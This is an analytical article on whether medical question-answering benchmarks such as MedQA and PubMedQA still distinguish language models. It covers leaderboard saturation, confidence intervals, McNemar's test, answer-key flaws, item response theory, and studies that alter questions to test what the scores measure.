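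| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% |

Some of these gains came from better prompting. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, which picks solved questions similar to the new one as examples, has the model write out its reasoning, and takes a majority vote over several runs with the options in different orders. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored 96.0% without Medprompt, using a simple prompt and no examples.

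The score in the last row comes from Nananukul and Kejriwal and is 17 questions lower than o1-preview's. The two studies used different prompts, and a gap of 17 questions could be due to chance, so the lower score doesn't mean that models have become worse.

High scores have also become cheap to achieve. In 2024, Nori and colleagues found that reaching 88%, 92% and 96% on the full test cost roughly $5, $50 and $500. Two years later, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 94.0%, and running it on all four of Nananukul and Kejriwal's benchmarks cost $0.84.

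### Why Vals AI stopped running MedQA

Vals AI, a company that tests models and publishes rankings, no longer runs MedQA on new releases because it considers the benchmark saturated. The top three models on Vals AI's final leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), are o1 (96.52%), GPT 5.1 (96.38%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (96.37%). OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and no newer model on the list scored higher.

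The crowding at the very top is a better reason than the one the company gives, which is that almost all recently released models score over 95%. In the company's own table, only 13 of the 95 entries are above 95%, and recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.06%) and GLM 5 (94.27%) are not among them.

These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. Vals AI drew 2,000 random questions from MedQA, whose English test split has only 1,273, so at least 727 must come from the training and development splits. If the company drew evenly from all 12,723 English questions, about 1,600 came from the training split, which developers are free to train on.

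The 96.52% headline score for o1 also seems to be an average over several versions of the questions, since no whole number of right answers out of 2,000 or 1,273 gives that percentage. Vals AI had used GPT-4o to add racial stereotypes about the patient, to see whether they changed the models' answers. In an earlier Vals AI report, *MedQA Benchmark*, o1-preview scored 95.00% on the unaltered questions, but its headline score, which included the altered ones, was 93.0%.

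Published MedQA scores for o1-preview are 93.0%, 95.0% and 96.0%. That three-point range is twenty times the gap between first and third place on the leaderboard. Near the bottom of the leaderboard, Llama 4 Maverick has 43.30%, although it scored 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. Command R+ has 2.65%, far below random guessing, and Vals AI reports that it sometimes left out the letter of its answer. Such low scores probably reflect answer formatting more than medical knowledge.

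### How much a score varies by chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all possible similar questions, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates this variation. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

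For a score of 96.5% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, the standard error is √(0.965 × 0.035/1,273), or 0.0052. The interval is therefore about ±1.0 point, from 95.5% to 97.5%. The smaller benchmarks are less precise:

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Value of one question (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 96.5% | 0.08 | ±1.0 |
| MedMCQA sample | 1,000 | 83.8% | 0.10 | ±2.3 |
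| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.6% | 0.20 | ±3.4 |
| MedBullets | 303 | 89.1% | 0.33 | ±3.5 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many questions. If two models answered separate sets of questions and scored 96.0% and 96.5%, each set would need about 11,000 questions for the gap to exceed its margin of error.

The formula accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. It leaves out the effects of prompt changes, leaked questions, wrong answer keys and variation between runs of the same model. Nori and colleagues ran each o1-preview test three times because of that variation between runs. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. MedBullets contains ten pairs of questions with identical text before the options, and four of those pairs have identical options too, so its true interval is slightly wider than the formula gives.

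### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually answer the same questions, so a tester can compare them question by question. McNemar's test does this using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either model.

Suppose that on MedQA, model A alone is right on 30 questions and model B alone is right on 20. A leads by 10 questions, or 0.79 percentage points. In 50 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 happens about 20% of the time, so the lead isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

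| Only A right | Only B right | A's lead (points) | Chance of a split this uneven if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 20 | 0.79 | 20% |
| 60 | 50 | 0.79 | 39% |
| 33 | 17 | 1.26 | 3% |

The first three rows have the same lead but very different odds. The test therefore requires each model's answer to each question, which a published pair of percentages does not provide.

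Without those answers, people often check whether the confidence intervals overlap, a cautious method that can miss real differences. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 94.7% on MedQA (interval 93.3 to 95.8) and MedGemma 27B scored 92.0% (90.4 to 93.4). The intervals overlap slightly, but a gap of 34 questions would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, even if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

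The four leading models in that study are much closer, with only nine questions separating first place from fourth on MedQA. That lead would be significant only if there were at most 17 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, which would mean that both missed at least 64 of the same questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that the table separates tiers of models but not positions within the top tier, which seems right. They base this on overlapping intervals, although they use McNemar's test elsewhere and have published the answers needed to run it on the top four.

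Testing many pairs of models also makes some differences look significant by chance. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about four or five pairs would probably look significantly different at the 5% level. Anyone who publishes a full ranking should use a stricter threshold, set by a method such as the Holm correction, which adjusts for the number of comparisons.

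### Questions that everyone gets right

All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main analysis answered the same 668 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly (52%), and all twelve missed another 12. These 680 questions affect every model's score equally, so only the other 593 can change the ranking.

Dropping the 668 easy questions would make the differences look larger without adding any information. Qwen 3.7 Plus would fall from 94.7% to 88.8% and Llama 3.1 8B from 67.5% to 31.6%, so the gap would grow from 27 to 57 percentage points. But the gap would still be 346 questions, and McNemar's test would give the same result.

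The number of useful questions also depends on which models are being compared. The 593 include many that only the weakest models miss. Across all four benchmarks, the four leading models disagreed on 445 of 3,076 questions, so at least 85% of the questions did not separate them.

### The highest score a flawless candidate could get

Some of MedQA's questions are flawed, so even a perfect doctor would lose marks. Saab and colleagues report that Google's physicians unanimously found answer-key errors in 2.9% of the questions, missing information in 3.8% and ambiguity in 0.7%.

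Errors in the answer key lower a flawless candidate's score by 2.9 points, and ambiguous questions lower it by another 0.35 if each has two equally good answers. The effect of missing information is harder to estimate, because a question can mention a picture that isn't needed to answer it.

| Questions with missing information | Points lost on them | Attainable maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate can answer all of them | 0 | 96.8% |
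| The candidate loses half of them | 1.9 | 94.9% |
| The candidate has to guess blindly at all of them | 2.85 | 93.9% |

If the written case is enough to answer at least half of these questions, the attainable maximum is roughly 95% to 97%.

The estimate treats the three kinds of flaw as separate and assumes that the unanimous votes found every error and were always right. A unanimous vote misses errors that only one or two physicians noticed, so the real maximum could be lower. It could also be higher, because some of the roughly 37 keys that the physicians rejected may be right. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results give some reason to think so. Only 12 MedQA questions had a recorded answer that none of their twelve models chose, so at least one model must have chosen the recorded answer on 25 or more of those 37. Weak models can match a key by luck, and others may have memorised it, but a few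 of the keys may be correct.

Nori and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have reached MedQA's "noise ceiling", and its score of 96.0% is consistent with that. It missed about 51 questions. If these included all 37 with rejected answer keys, it missed about 14 of the other 1,236 and got 98.9% of them right.

A higher score would be suspicious. A model that scores 98% misses only 25 questions, so it must match at least 12 of the 37 answer keys that the physicians rejected. It could have memorised those answers, or learned the same outdated facts as the people who wrote them. A tester can check this by scoring the model on those 37 questions alone. If it gives the rejected answer far more often than equally strong models do, memorisation is the most likely explanation. If all the strong models give it, a specialist should check whether the physicians were wrong.

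On some medical tests, a score above 97% isn't suspicious. o1-preview scored 98.2% on 275 questions from Japan's 2024 licensing examination, which took place after the model's training cutoff. The Japanese questions seem easier than MedQA's, since GPT-4o scored 92.7% on them and 84.4% on MedQA, but their answer key must also contain few errors.

### Which models the tests still separate

The full results from Nananukul and Kejriwal show where the four benchmarks remain useful:

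| Model | MedQA (95% interval) | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% (93.3–95.8) | 83.8% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% (93.3–95.8) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% (93.0–95.6) | 82.4% | 76.0% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0% (92.5–95.1) | 81.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% (90.4–93.4) | 79.7% | 77.4% | 82.5% |
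| Qwen 3.5 35B | 91.9% (90.3–93.3) | 77.3% | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% (90.3–93.3) | 74.1% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6% (88.8–92.1) | 75.5% | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% (88.1–91.4) | 79.4% | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% (86.9–90.4) | 80.8% | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% (83.5–87.4) | 73.0% | 74.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% (83.3–87.1) | 68.8% | 75.0% | 72.3% |
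| Ministral 8B | 77.4% (75.0–79.6) | 69.3% | 77.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% (64.9–70.0) | 58.4% | 77.8% | 57.4% |

The top four models have overlapping intervals on every benchmark, but scores still separate small models. Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size, yet their MedQA scores differ by 24 points. Part of that gap reflects age, since Llama 3.1 8B came out twenty months earlier, but the difference matters to a hospital that can run only a small model. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on MedQA and found a mean score of 78.4%, well below the top scores.

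A harder test can separate two good models with far fewer questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash leads Qwen 3.5 9B by 2 points on MedQA, which is barely significant if we treat the two scores as independent. On MedBullets it leads by 11 points, which is clearly significant even though MedBullets has less than a quarter as many questions.

A test can also be so hard that it separates weak models poorly, even though it leaves the best ones room to improve. On MedXpertQA, the most difficult of the automatically marked benchmarks in *Medmarks*, large models averaged about 29% and the smallest about 15%, a gap of 14 points. On an easy test of medical codes, the same groups were 53 points apart.

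### Why PubMedQA scores stopped rising

GPT-4 scored 81.2% on PubMedQA in 2023, and the best model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's table scored 81.6% in 2026, a gain of two correct answers. In April 2026, GPT-4 with Medprompt still led the official PubMedQA leaderboard with an entry from November 2023. The remaining questions may be too hard for today's models, or the answer key may be too inconsistent for any model to match it more often.

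Difficulty is probably not the main reason, because stronger models barely outscore weaker ones on PubMedQA. On average, each provider's larger model beat its smaller one by 8.8 points on MedQA but by only 1.3 on PubMedQA. Llama 3.1 8B, which came last on the other three benchmarks, scored 77.8% on PubMedQA, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The models also make the same mistakes. The twelve in the main analysis averaged 77.9%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time, but the actual vote scored 82.2%. The shared errors could come from questions that are hard for everyone, an answer key that records an unexpected answer, or the same misunderstanding of the task.

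The human results suggest that the answer key is limiting scores. Jin and colleagues report that the annotator who read each paper's conclusion matched the final key only 90.4% of the time. Models don't see the conclusion, so the highest score they can reach is probably below 90%. The second annotator, who didn't see it either, matched the key 78.0% of the time, almost exactly the models' average.

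About 55 of the 500 questions have the answer "maybe", which could explain much of the shortfall. If Qwen 3.7 Plus missed all of them, they would account for 60% of its 92 errors, and it would have scored about 92% on the rest. A model that hasn't seen the dataset's narrow rules for "maybe" has to guess when that answer applies.

An inconsistent key therefore explains the plateau better than difficulty does, though the evidence is indirect. A tester could check by scoring "yes", "no" and "maybe" questions separately, then repeating the test with the annotators' rules in the prompt. If scores rose sharply, the models had been misjudging the annotators' convention. The tester could also show the models the conclusions, which in 2019 raised the score of the paper's best type of model from 68.1% to 80.8%. If current models still scored well below 100% with the conclusions, most of the remaining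 errors would have little to do with interpreting data.

PubMedQA now separates models less well than MedQA, and a test can saturate at 80% if its answer key prevents higher scores. Yet one database of benchmark results labels Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* "saturated" but not the lab's *MedHELM PubMedQA*, and Nananukul and Kejriwal likewise describe only the licensing-exam benchmark, MedQA, as saturated. MedMCQA may also be saturating. Its best score in 2026 was 83.8%, while o1-preview scored 83.9% in 2024 on a larger set of questions from the same split.

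### Weighting questions by what they reveal

Accuracy gives every question equal weight. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each question reveals about the models that answer it. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of being right. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a question has *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, a model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of answering it correctly, and one with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. If *a* were 0.2, the chances would be 45% and 55%, and the question would do little to distinguish the two models.

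Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, applied this model to 71 language models and 1,100 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA, with 100 questions for each of 11 topics. They dropped questions that didn't seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic, which left 645. They then estimated the questions' properties from the answers of 57 models, and used those properties to predict how the other 14 would answer questions that hadn't been used to estimate those models' ability. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time.

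The resulting rankings differed only slightly from rankings by accuracy. Luo and colleagues compared both with rankings from outside benchmarks. On the six where the agreement was reasonably clear, they report that their method agreed better on four and tied on two. But some of the improvements are tiny. On one benchmark with 12 models, the improvement is equivalent to reordering about one pair out of 66. The two-parameter formula also ignores guessing. It lets a weak model's chance of a correct answer fall towards zero, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

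The estimates may be more useful for choosing questions than for ranking models. A question that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones has negative discrimination and may have a wrong key, so a benchmark builder can send it for review. In adaptive testing, software uses the difficulty estimates and the model's earlier answers to pick each new question, which avoids questions that are far too easy or too hard for that model. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tried this with 38 models on medical questions.

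### Reasons to keep a saturated test

Readers of Vals AI's rankings of new models would learn almost nothing from another MedQA score of about 96%. Nananukul and Kejriwal would keep the older benchmarks but change how researchers use them. Their own results give one good reason to keep the tests, because they still separate the small models that a hospital could run itself.

A saturated test can also show whether a change has made a model worse. Warner and colleagues found that compressing a model's parameters to 8 bits each did little harm, while compressing them to 4 bits consistently lowered scores. A team that compresses a model to fit its own hardware can run MedQA before and after, then compare the two sets of answers with McNemar's test. A sudden low score is also useful, because if a strong model gets 43%, the cause is probably a formatting or software problem that would affect other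 tests too.

The older tests are also the only ones with scores from 2020 or earlier, and they are cheap to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $3 to run both Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 3,076 questions. The 24-point gap between the two models on MedQA is far too large to be chance.

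## Changing the questions to see what the score rests on

A model that scores 95% on MedQA may have reasoned through each case, recognised the right option on seeing it, or remembered the question, and the score doesn't show which. Researchers try to find out by altering the questions while keeping the medicine the same. A doctor who knows that a patient needs adenosine will still know it if the options are labelled with Roman numerals or removed. If a model's answer changes, its score may have depended on something other than medical knowledge. But many alterations also make the task harder or the marking stricter, so a drop in accuracy may have other causes.

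### One question, altered three ways

The invented question about the woman with palpitations had four options: electrical cardioversion, intravenous adenosine, oral warfarin and emergency coronary angiography. Researchers commonly alter questions like this in three ways.

| Alteration | What changes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Options removed | The question ends "What is the most appropriate next step?" | Adenosine, in any wording |
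| Right option replaced | Option B becomes "None of the other answers" | B |
| Irrelevant text added | The case now includes "Her brother takes warfarin for a clot in his leg" | B, adenosine |

Each version has its own problem. Without the options, some doctors would suggest intravenous verapamil, another drug that can stop this rhythm, and a judge who has only the key would mark them wrong. If adenosine is replaced, a candidate might choose cardioversion, because it also works and is the best treatment left on the list. The added sentence causes the fewest problems, because the options, the key and the odds of a lucky guess stay the same.

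### Taking the options away

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 questions and had a model judge compare each free-text answer with the answer key. Mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 23 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options, by eliminating bad ones or recognising the right one.

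About 6 of the 31 points lost could simply be lucky guesses. With four options, a model that can answer about 76% of the questions without guessing, and guesses blindly on the rest, would score 82.3%.

Other questions make no sense without their options, such as a MedMCQA question that says bacteria in biofilms resist antibiotics "by all of the following except". In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to identify which questions could stand alone. They kept 1,259 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions but only about 3,000 of MedMCQA's 4,183. If the models could answer none of the remaining 28% of MedMCQA without options, that would account for up to 8 points of the pooled drop. Such questions would explain almost none of the drop on MedQA, where mean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 59.3%.

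#### The same models under a more generous judge

Both studies tested the same two open models from OpenAI. The models' multiple-choice scores differed little between the studies, but their scores without answer options were very different.

| Model and benchmark | Nananukul and Kejriwal: with options → without | Cocchieri and colleagues: with options → without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedQA | 90.6% → 68.2% | 91.8% → 89.6% |
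| GPT-OSS 20B, MedQA | 85.3% → 62.0% | 85.8% → 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedMCQA | 75.5% → 42.4% | 76.6% → 69.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedMCQA | 68.8% → 34.5% | 70.8% → 65.2% |

Removing the answer options from MedQA lowered these models' scores by 22 or 23 points in one study and by 2 in the other. The two teams used almost the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from how each team marked the answers.

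Cocchieri and colleagues marked answers in two steps. A model judge first matched each answer to the closest of the original options. If no option matched, a second judge checked whether the answer was a valid alternative. In one example, a model gave the answer olopatadine eye drops for an allergy, and the judge matched this to ketotifen, a different drug that works in a similar way. A judge that looked only for the keyed answer might have rejected it.

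This method can be too generous. If a model suggested only "a drug to restore normal rhythm" for the woman with palpitations, the judge could match that to adenosine because no other option fits, so the options would still have helped the model. The second judge also accepted iron-deficiency anaemia as an answer to the question about a young woman's nails, which is missing its photograph, although none of the options mentions anaemia. A medical expert reviewed 200 of this judge's decisions and found about 81% fully correct and another 7% partly acceptable.

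Nananukul and Kejriwal had a veterinarian review 50 of their judge's verdicts, and the veterinarian agreed with 49. But the veterinarian worked from the answer key, so the agreement mainly shows that the judge applied the key consistently. It is weaker evidence that the rejected answers were medically unsound.

The true drop in score from removing MedQA's answer options is therefore somewhere between 2 and 23 points for these two models. Clinicians could narrow this range by marking a sample of the free-text answers without seeing the key or the options.

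#### Less reasoning, or less knowledge?

The models also wrote much less when they had no options. Across the twelve models, Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded an average of about 2,200 tokens per question with the options and 700 without them, counting both the prompt and the reply. The three models with the largest drops in accuracy, MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B, also had the largest drops in token use, about 90% compared with 25% to 77% for the others.

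Shorter reasoning may therefore explain part of their drop. That possibility also weakens the suggestion that medically trained models depend more on the options, which is based on the two MedGemma models. In ReMedQA, MedGemma 4B scored higher on MedQA without options (73.0%) than with them (65.7%). Its multiple-choice score was 20 points lower in ReMedQA than in the other study, so the two setups must have differed in more than the marking. A fair comparison would give each model the same reasoning settings in both formats and check that it used them.

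### Seven versions of every question

ReMedQA takes questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU, and contains seven versions of each: the original, one without options, and five altered multiple-choice versions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 88.9% | 64.6% |
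| Right option always in position D | 90.1% | 88.3% | 60.1% |
| Option letters removed | 89.3% | 86.0% | 60.1% |
| Roman numerals instead of letters | 80.8% | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| Pick the three wrong options | 90.1% | 82.2% | 40.7% |
| Right option replaced by "None of the provided options" | 64.1% | 55.2% | 5.9% |
| No options | 85.8% | 84.6% | 69.9% |

Cocchieri and colleagues summarise the results with two measures. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. If a model answers "adenosine" to six versions of the palpitations question but picks cardioversion when "none" replaces adenosine, the question counts towards neither measure. If it picks cardioversion or its equivalent in all seven versions, the question counts towards ReCon only.

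GPT-5-mini did best, with a ReAcc of 58.0% and a ReCon of 62.8%, far below its 90.6% on the original questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a ReAcc of 45.6%, and MedGemma 4B had 3.3%.

These figures make the models look more erratic than they are. ReAcc can't be higher than a model's accuracy on the hardest version of the questions, which is 64.1% for GPT-5-mini. Without the "none" questions, GPT-5-mini's ReAcc rises to 72.4% and its ReCon to 82.7%. The "none" version therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap between its ReAcc and its score on the original questions.

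Dropping that version also reverses one of the paper's main findings, that medical training doesn't make a model more reliable. With all seven versions, only one of the three medically trained models has a higher ReAcc than the general model it was built from, but all three do with the other six. Cocchieri and colleagues note this in an appendix and suggest that medical training may teach a model to assume that one of the options is always right.

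Using Roman numerals as labels lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 10 points and the scores of OpenAI's two open models by 5 each, but no other model lost more than about 1 point. A new label is unlikely to affect medical knowledge, so these models may have given their answers in a form that the marking program didn't expect. Reading a few dozen of the replies marked wrong would probably show whether they did.

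The reasoning models also ran only once per version, at settings that allow their answers to vary between runs, so some would have changed a few answers even if the question had stayed the same. Running the original question seven times would show how much inconsistency to expect, and only inconsistency beyond that would be due to the alterations.

#### Hiding the question instead

The opposite test removes information that a model should need to answer. Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions and showed three models only the options. GPT-5-mini still chose the right option for 44.1% of MedQA questions and 51.8% of MMLU questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Gu (2025) describes a similar case in which GPT-5 answered a question correctly without its image but justified the answer with faulty reasoning.

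Results on MedQA and MedMCQA suggest that clues in the options add several points to a strong model's score, not dozens. GPT-5-mini scored 44.1% on MedQA from the options alone, but it could answer most of the same questions properly when it saw them, so its full score of 94.4% does not include 44 unearned points. Suppose it uses clues in the options only when it doesn't know the answer, and is then right 44.1% of the time. It would need to know 90.0% of the answers to score 94.4%, and it scored 90.1% without options. The same calculation for MedMCQA gives 70%, while its measured score without options was 76%, so the close match on MedQA is partly luck.

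However, the test can't separate clues from memory, because the prompt told the models that they had trained on the dataset and should try to recall the answer. Some correct answers were also lucky. Given four setting times for alginate, a dental impression material, GPT-5-mini wrote about how long a muscle relaxant lasts and still picked the right option, three to four minutes.

To keep models from answering from memory, Griot and colleagues invented an organ, the Glianorex, and generated textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it. No model could have learned facts about the organ before the questions existed. A model that scores above chance without reading the textbook must be using general knowledge or clues in the wording.

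### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the correct choice, and 68 questions went into the test. All six models scored lower on the altered questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1's score fell the least, from 92.65% to 83.82%, a difference of six questions. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 95.59% to 79.41%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.88% to 42.65%.

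Bedi and colleagues argue that the change shouldn't affect a model that reasons, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the altered task requires more knowledge. To answer the original palpitations question, a candidate only has to think that adenosine is better than cardioversion, while the altered one requires them to be confident that cardioversion is wrong as a next step, without seeing a better option. Human candidates might also do worse on the altered questions, but the study didn't test any.

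The clinician's check matters a great deal, because only 68 of the 100 questions ended up in the test. Cocchieri and colleagues made the same kind of replacement with a program, without checking each question. If about a third of their altered MedQA questions still had another defensible answer, GPT-5-mini's 72.4% on them would be close to the highest score possible. The actual share may be lower, since they had already removed questions that depend on comparing options.

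MedGemma 4B got 5.9% of these questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It must have avoided the "none" option almost completely, so a score this low reflects that habit more than a lack of knowledge.

The opposite habit, favoring "None", inflates scores. "None" is the right answer to every question in this kind of test, so a program that always chose it would get 100%. Lasik and colleagues found that MediPhi, a small medical model, came close to doing this on their altered Polish questions. It was the only one of their 21 models to improve on those questions, and they traced the gain to its preference for "None of the answers is correct".

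Test builders can control for a model's tendency to avoid or overuse "none" by putting it in place of a wrong option in half of the questions and the correct option in the other half. A model that avoids "none" will then do well on the first half and badly on the second, and a model that overuses it will do the reverse.

### Thirty points lost on Polish examinations

Lasik and colleagues altered 26,077 questions from Polish examinations for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones. The second average covers three changes: replacing the right option with "none", removing options such as "C and D are correct", and removing ready-made combinations of statements. They report results for questions converted to free text separately.

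An invented example shows why the combinations matter. A question asks which statements about adenosine are true:

1. It slows conduction between the upper and lower chambers of the heart.
2. It stays active in the blood for hours.
3. It can cause flushing.
4. Doctors give it as a slow infusion for this rhythm.

The options are "1 and 2", "1 and 3", "2 and 4", "1, 3 and 4" and "2, 3 and 4". Someone who knows only that statements 2 and 4 are false can eliminate every option except the correct one, "1 and 3". The altered version gives no combinations, and an answer counts only if it lists exactly statements 1 and 3. That requires four correct judgements instead of two. A model that is right about each statement 90% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 66% of the time. The chance of a correct blind guess also falls from one in five to one in fifteen.

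The 30-point drop therefore doesn't mean that 30 points of the original score were false. Qwen3.5-122B may have known just as much medicine in both versions and lost marks because it had to get every statement right. Giving credit for each statement would show how much it knew. Exact matching is reasonable for testing complete knowledge, but the two scores measure different things.

The contamination check also leaves the question open. Lasik and colleagues point out that the signs of exposure were too weak to match the drops in accuracy, but Qwen3.5-122B was not among the six models checked. The check did include the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, which showed the weakest signs of exposure, or close to it, yet lost 34 points on the altered questions. Memorisation is therefore probably not the main cause of the smaller model's drop.

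Instructions alone can change a score just as much. Lasik and colleagues ran the unaltered questions with two sets of instructions. The older set included a sample answer, which some models tended to copy. The newer set left it out and, where possible, restricted output to valid answers. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% with the older set to 55.8% with the newer one, with no change in its medical knowledge. Anyone reporting a drop on altered questions should first check that the model can follow the new format.

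On the free-text questions, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1%. The model judge that marked the answers was somewhat lenient. Of 743 answers from four models other than Qwen3.5-122B, it accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220. Some of the disagreements involved invented or misused Polish medical terms, which the judge tended to overlook if the answer resembled the key.

### Adding a sentence that doesn't matter

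Examination questions leave out most of the irrelevant details found in real medical notes. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built MedDistractQA by adding simulated real-world distractions to questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The distractions lowered models' performance. Two common remedies, letting the model look up documents and training it further on medical text, didn't remove the effect and sometimes made performance worse. The researchers attribute this to a basic inability to separate relevant from irrelevant clinical information.

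That conclusion needs a control, because any added sentence makes a question longer and breaks up familiar wording. In the palpitations case, a tester could compare the sentence about the brother's warfarin with a neutral one of the same length, such as "Her brother drove her to the hospital in his car". If both lower accuracy equally, the cause is the added length or the break in familiar wording. If only the first does, and models start choosing warfarin, they are confusing the brother's treatment with the patient's.

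A clinician should also confirm that each distraction is irrelevant. A sentence about a brother who died suddenly at 30 would be relevant, because it could point to an inherited heart condition. Newer work has moved on to fixing the problem, and *EXCISE* (2026) is about finding distracting sentences in medical questions and removing them.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model can lose accuracy on altered questions because it had memorised the originals, it relied on the answer options, the new task is harder, or the marking or format has changed. This makes the results of the drug-name swap ambiguous.

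| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Alter questions written after the model's training cutoff in the same way | A smaller drop on the new questions |
| Reliance on the options | Show the options alone, using new questions | Accuracy well above chance |
| A harder task | Give both versions to human candidates | Candidates lose accuracy too |
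| Format or marking | Repeat the unaltered questions, and have clinicians mark a sample of answers | Much of the drop disappears |

The most informative experiment would test both models and human candidates on new questions. Clinicians would write a few hundred questions after the models' release, each in an original and an altered version. Candidates would see one version of each question, chosen at random, and models would answer both. Suppose the alterations lower a model's score by 30 points on old questions and 27 on new ones of similar difficulty, while candidates' scores on the new questions fall by 18. Memorisation would then account for about 3 points of the model's 30-point drop, and the harder task for roughly 18. The other 9 would be specific to the model, and could reflect reliance on the options or trouble with the format.

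The subtraction is approximate, because a task can be harder for people than for models. It would still be a large improvement on the existing evidence, since Nananukul and Kejriwal, Cocchieri and colleagues, and Bedi and colleagues all measured how much models' scores fell without asking people to answer the altered questions.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the size of a drop is a poor estimate of how much of a score is undeserved. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, provided the models are tested with the same format and reasoning settings. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points and Llama-3.3-70B lost 38, a gap too large to be chance. Question difficulty can't explain it either, because both models answered the same 68 questions.

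### Whether scores track clinical evaluations

Altered questions are still examination questions, so a more direct way to judge a benchmark is to see whether models that score well on it also do well in clinical evaluations. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 such evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. Among the benchmarks they examined, MedQA best predicted the results of the clinical evaluations.

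A correlation of 0.59 is useful, but squaring it suggests that benchmark ranks account for only about 35% of the variation in clinical ranks. The benchmarks agreed with each other much more closely than with the clinical evaluations, so adding a second or third exam benchmark would probably give little new information about clinical ability. Kim and Yoon also found that MedQA did not cover communication with patients, care over time or the extraction of information from records.

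The result is hard to apply to today's best models. A correlation across 85 models depends heavily on the contrast between weak and strong ones, and it could be close to zero among models that all score about 95%. The top performers in the analysis were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The 168 studies also differed in their tasks, graders and standards, which adds noise and could make the correlation look weaker than it is.

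*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) matched MedQA questions with similar real cases and measured how often a model that got the question right also got the case right. That rate was barely higher than the model's accuracy on real cases overall, and accuracy was generally lower on the real cases than on MedQA.

The lack of a difference is partly a result of arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 90% of the MedQA questions and 60% of the real cases right. Even if it answered the matching question correctly for every case it got right, its accuracy on cases whose matching question it answered correctly would be only 67%, compared with 60% overall. The method can therefore reveal little about a model with a very high MedQA score. The drop in accuracy on real cases is more informative, although those cases also differed from the MedQA questions in having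 no answer options.

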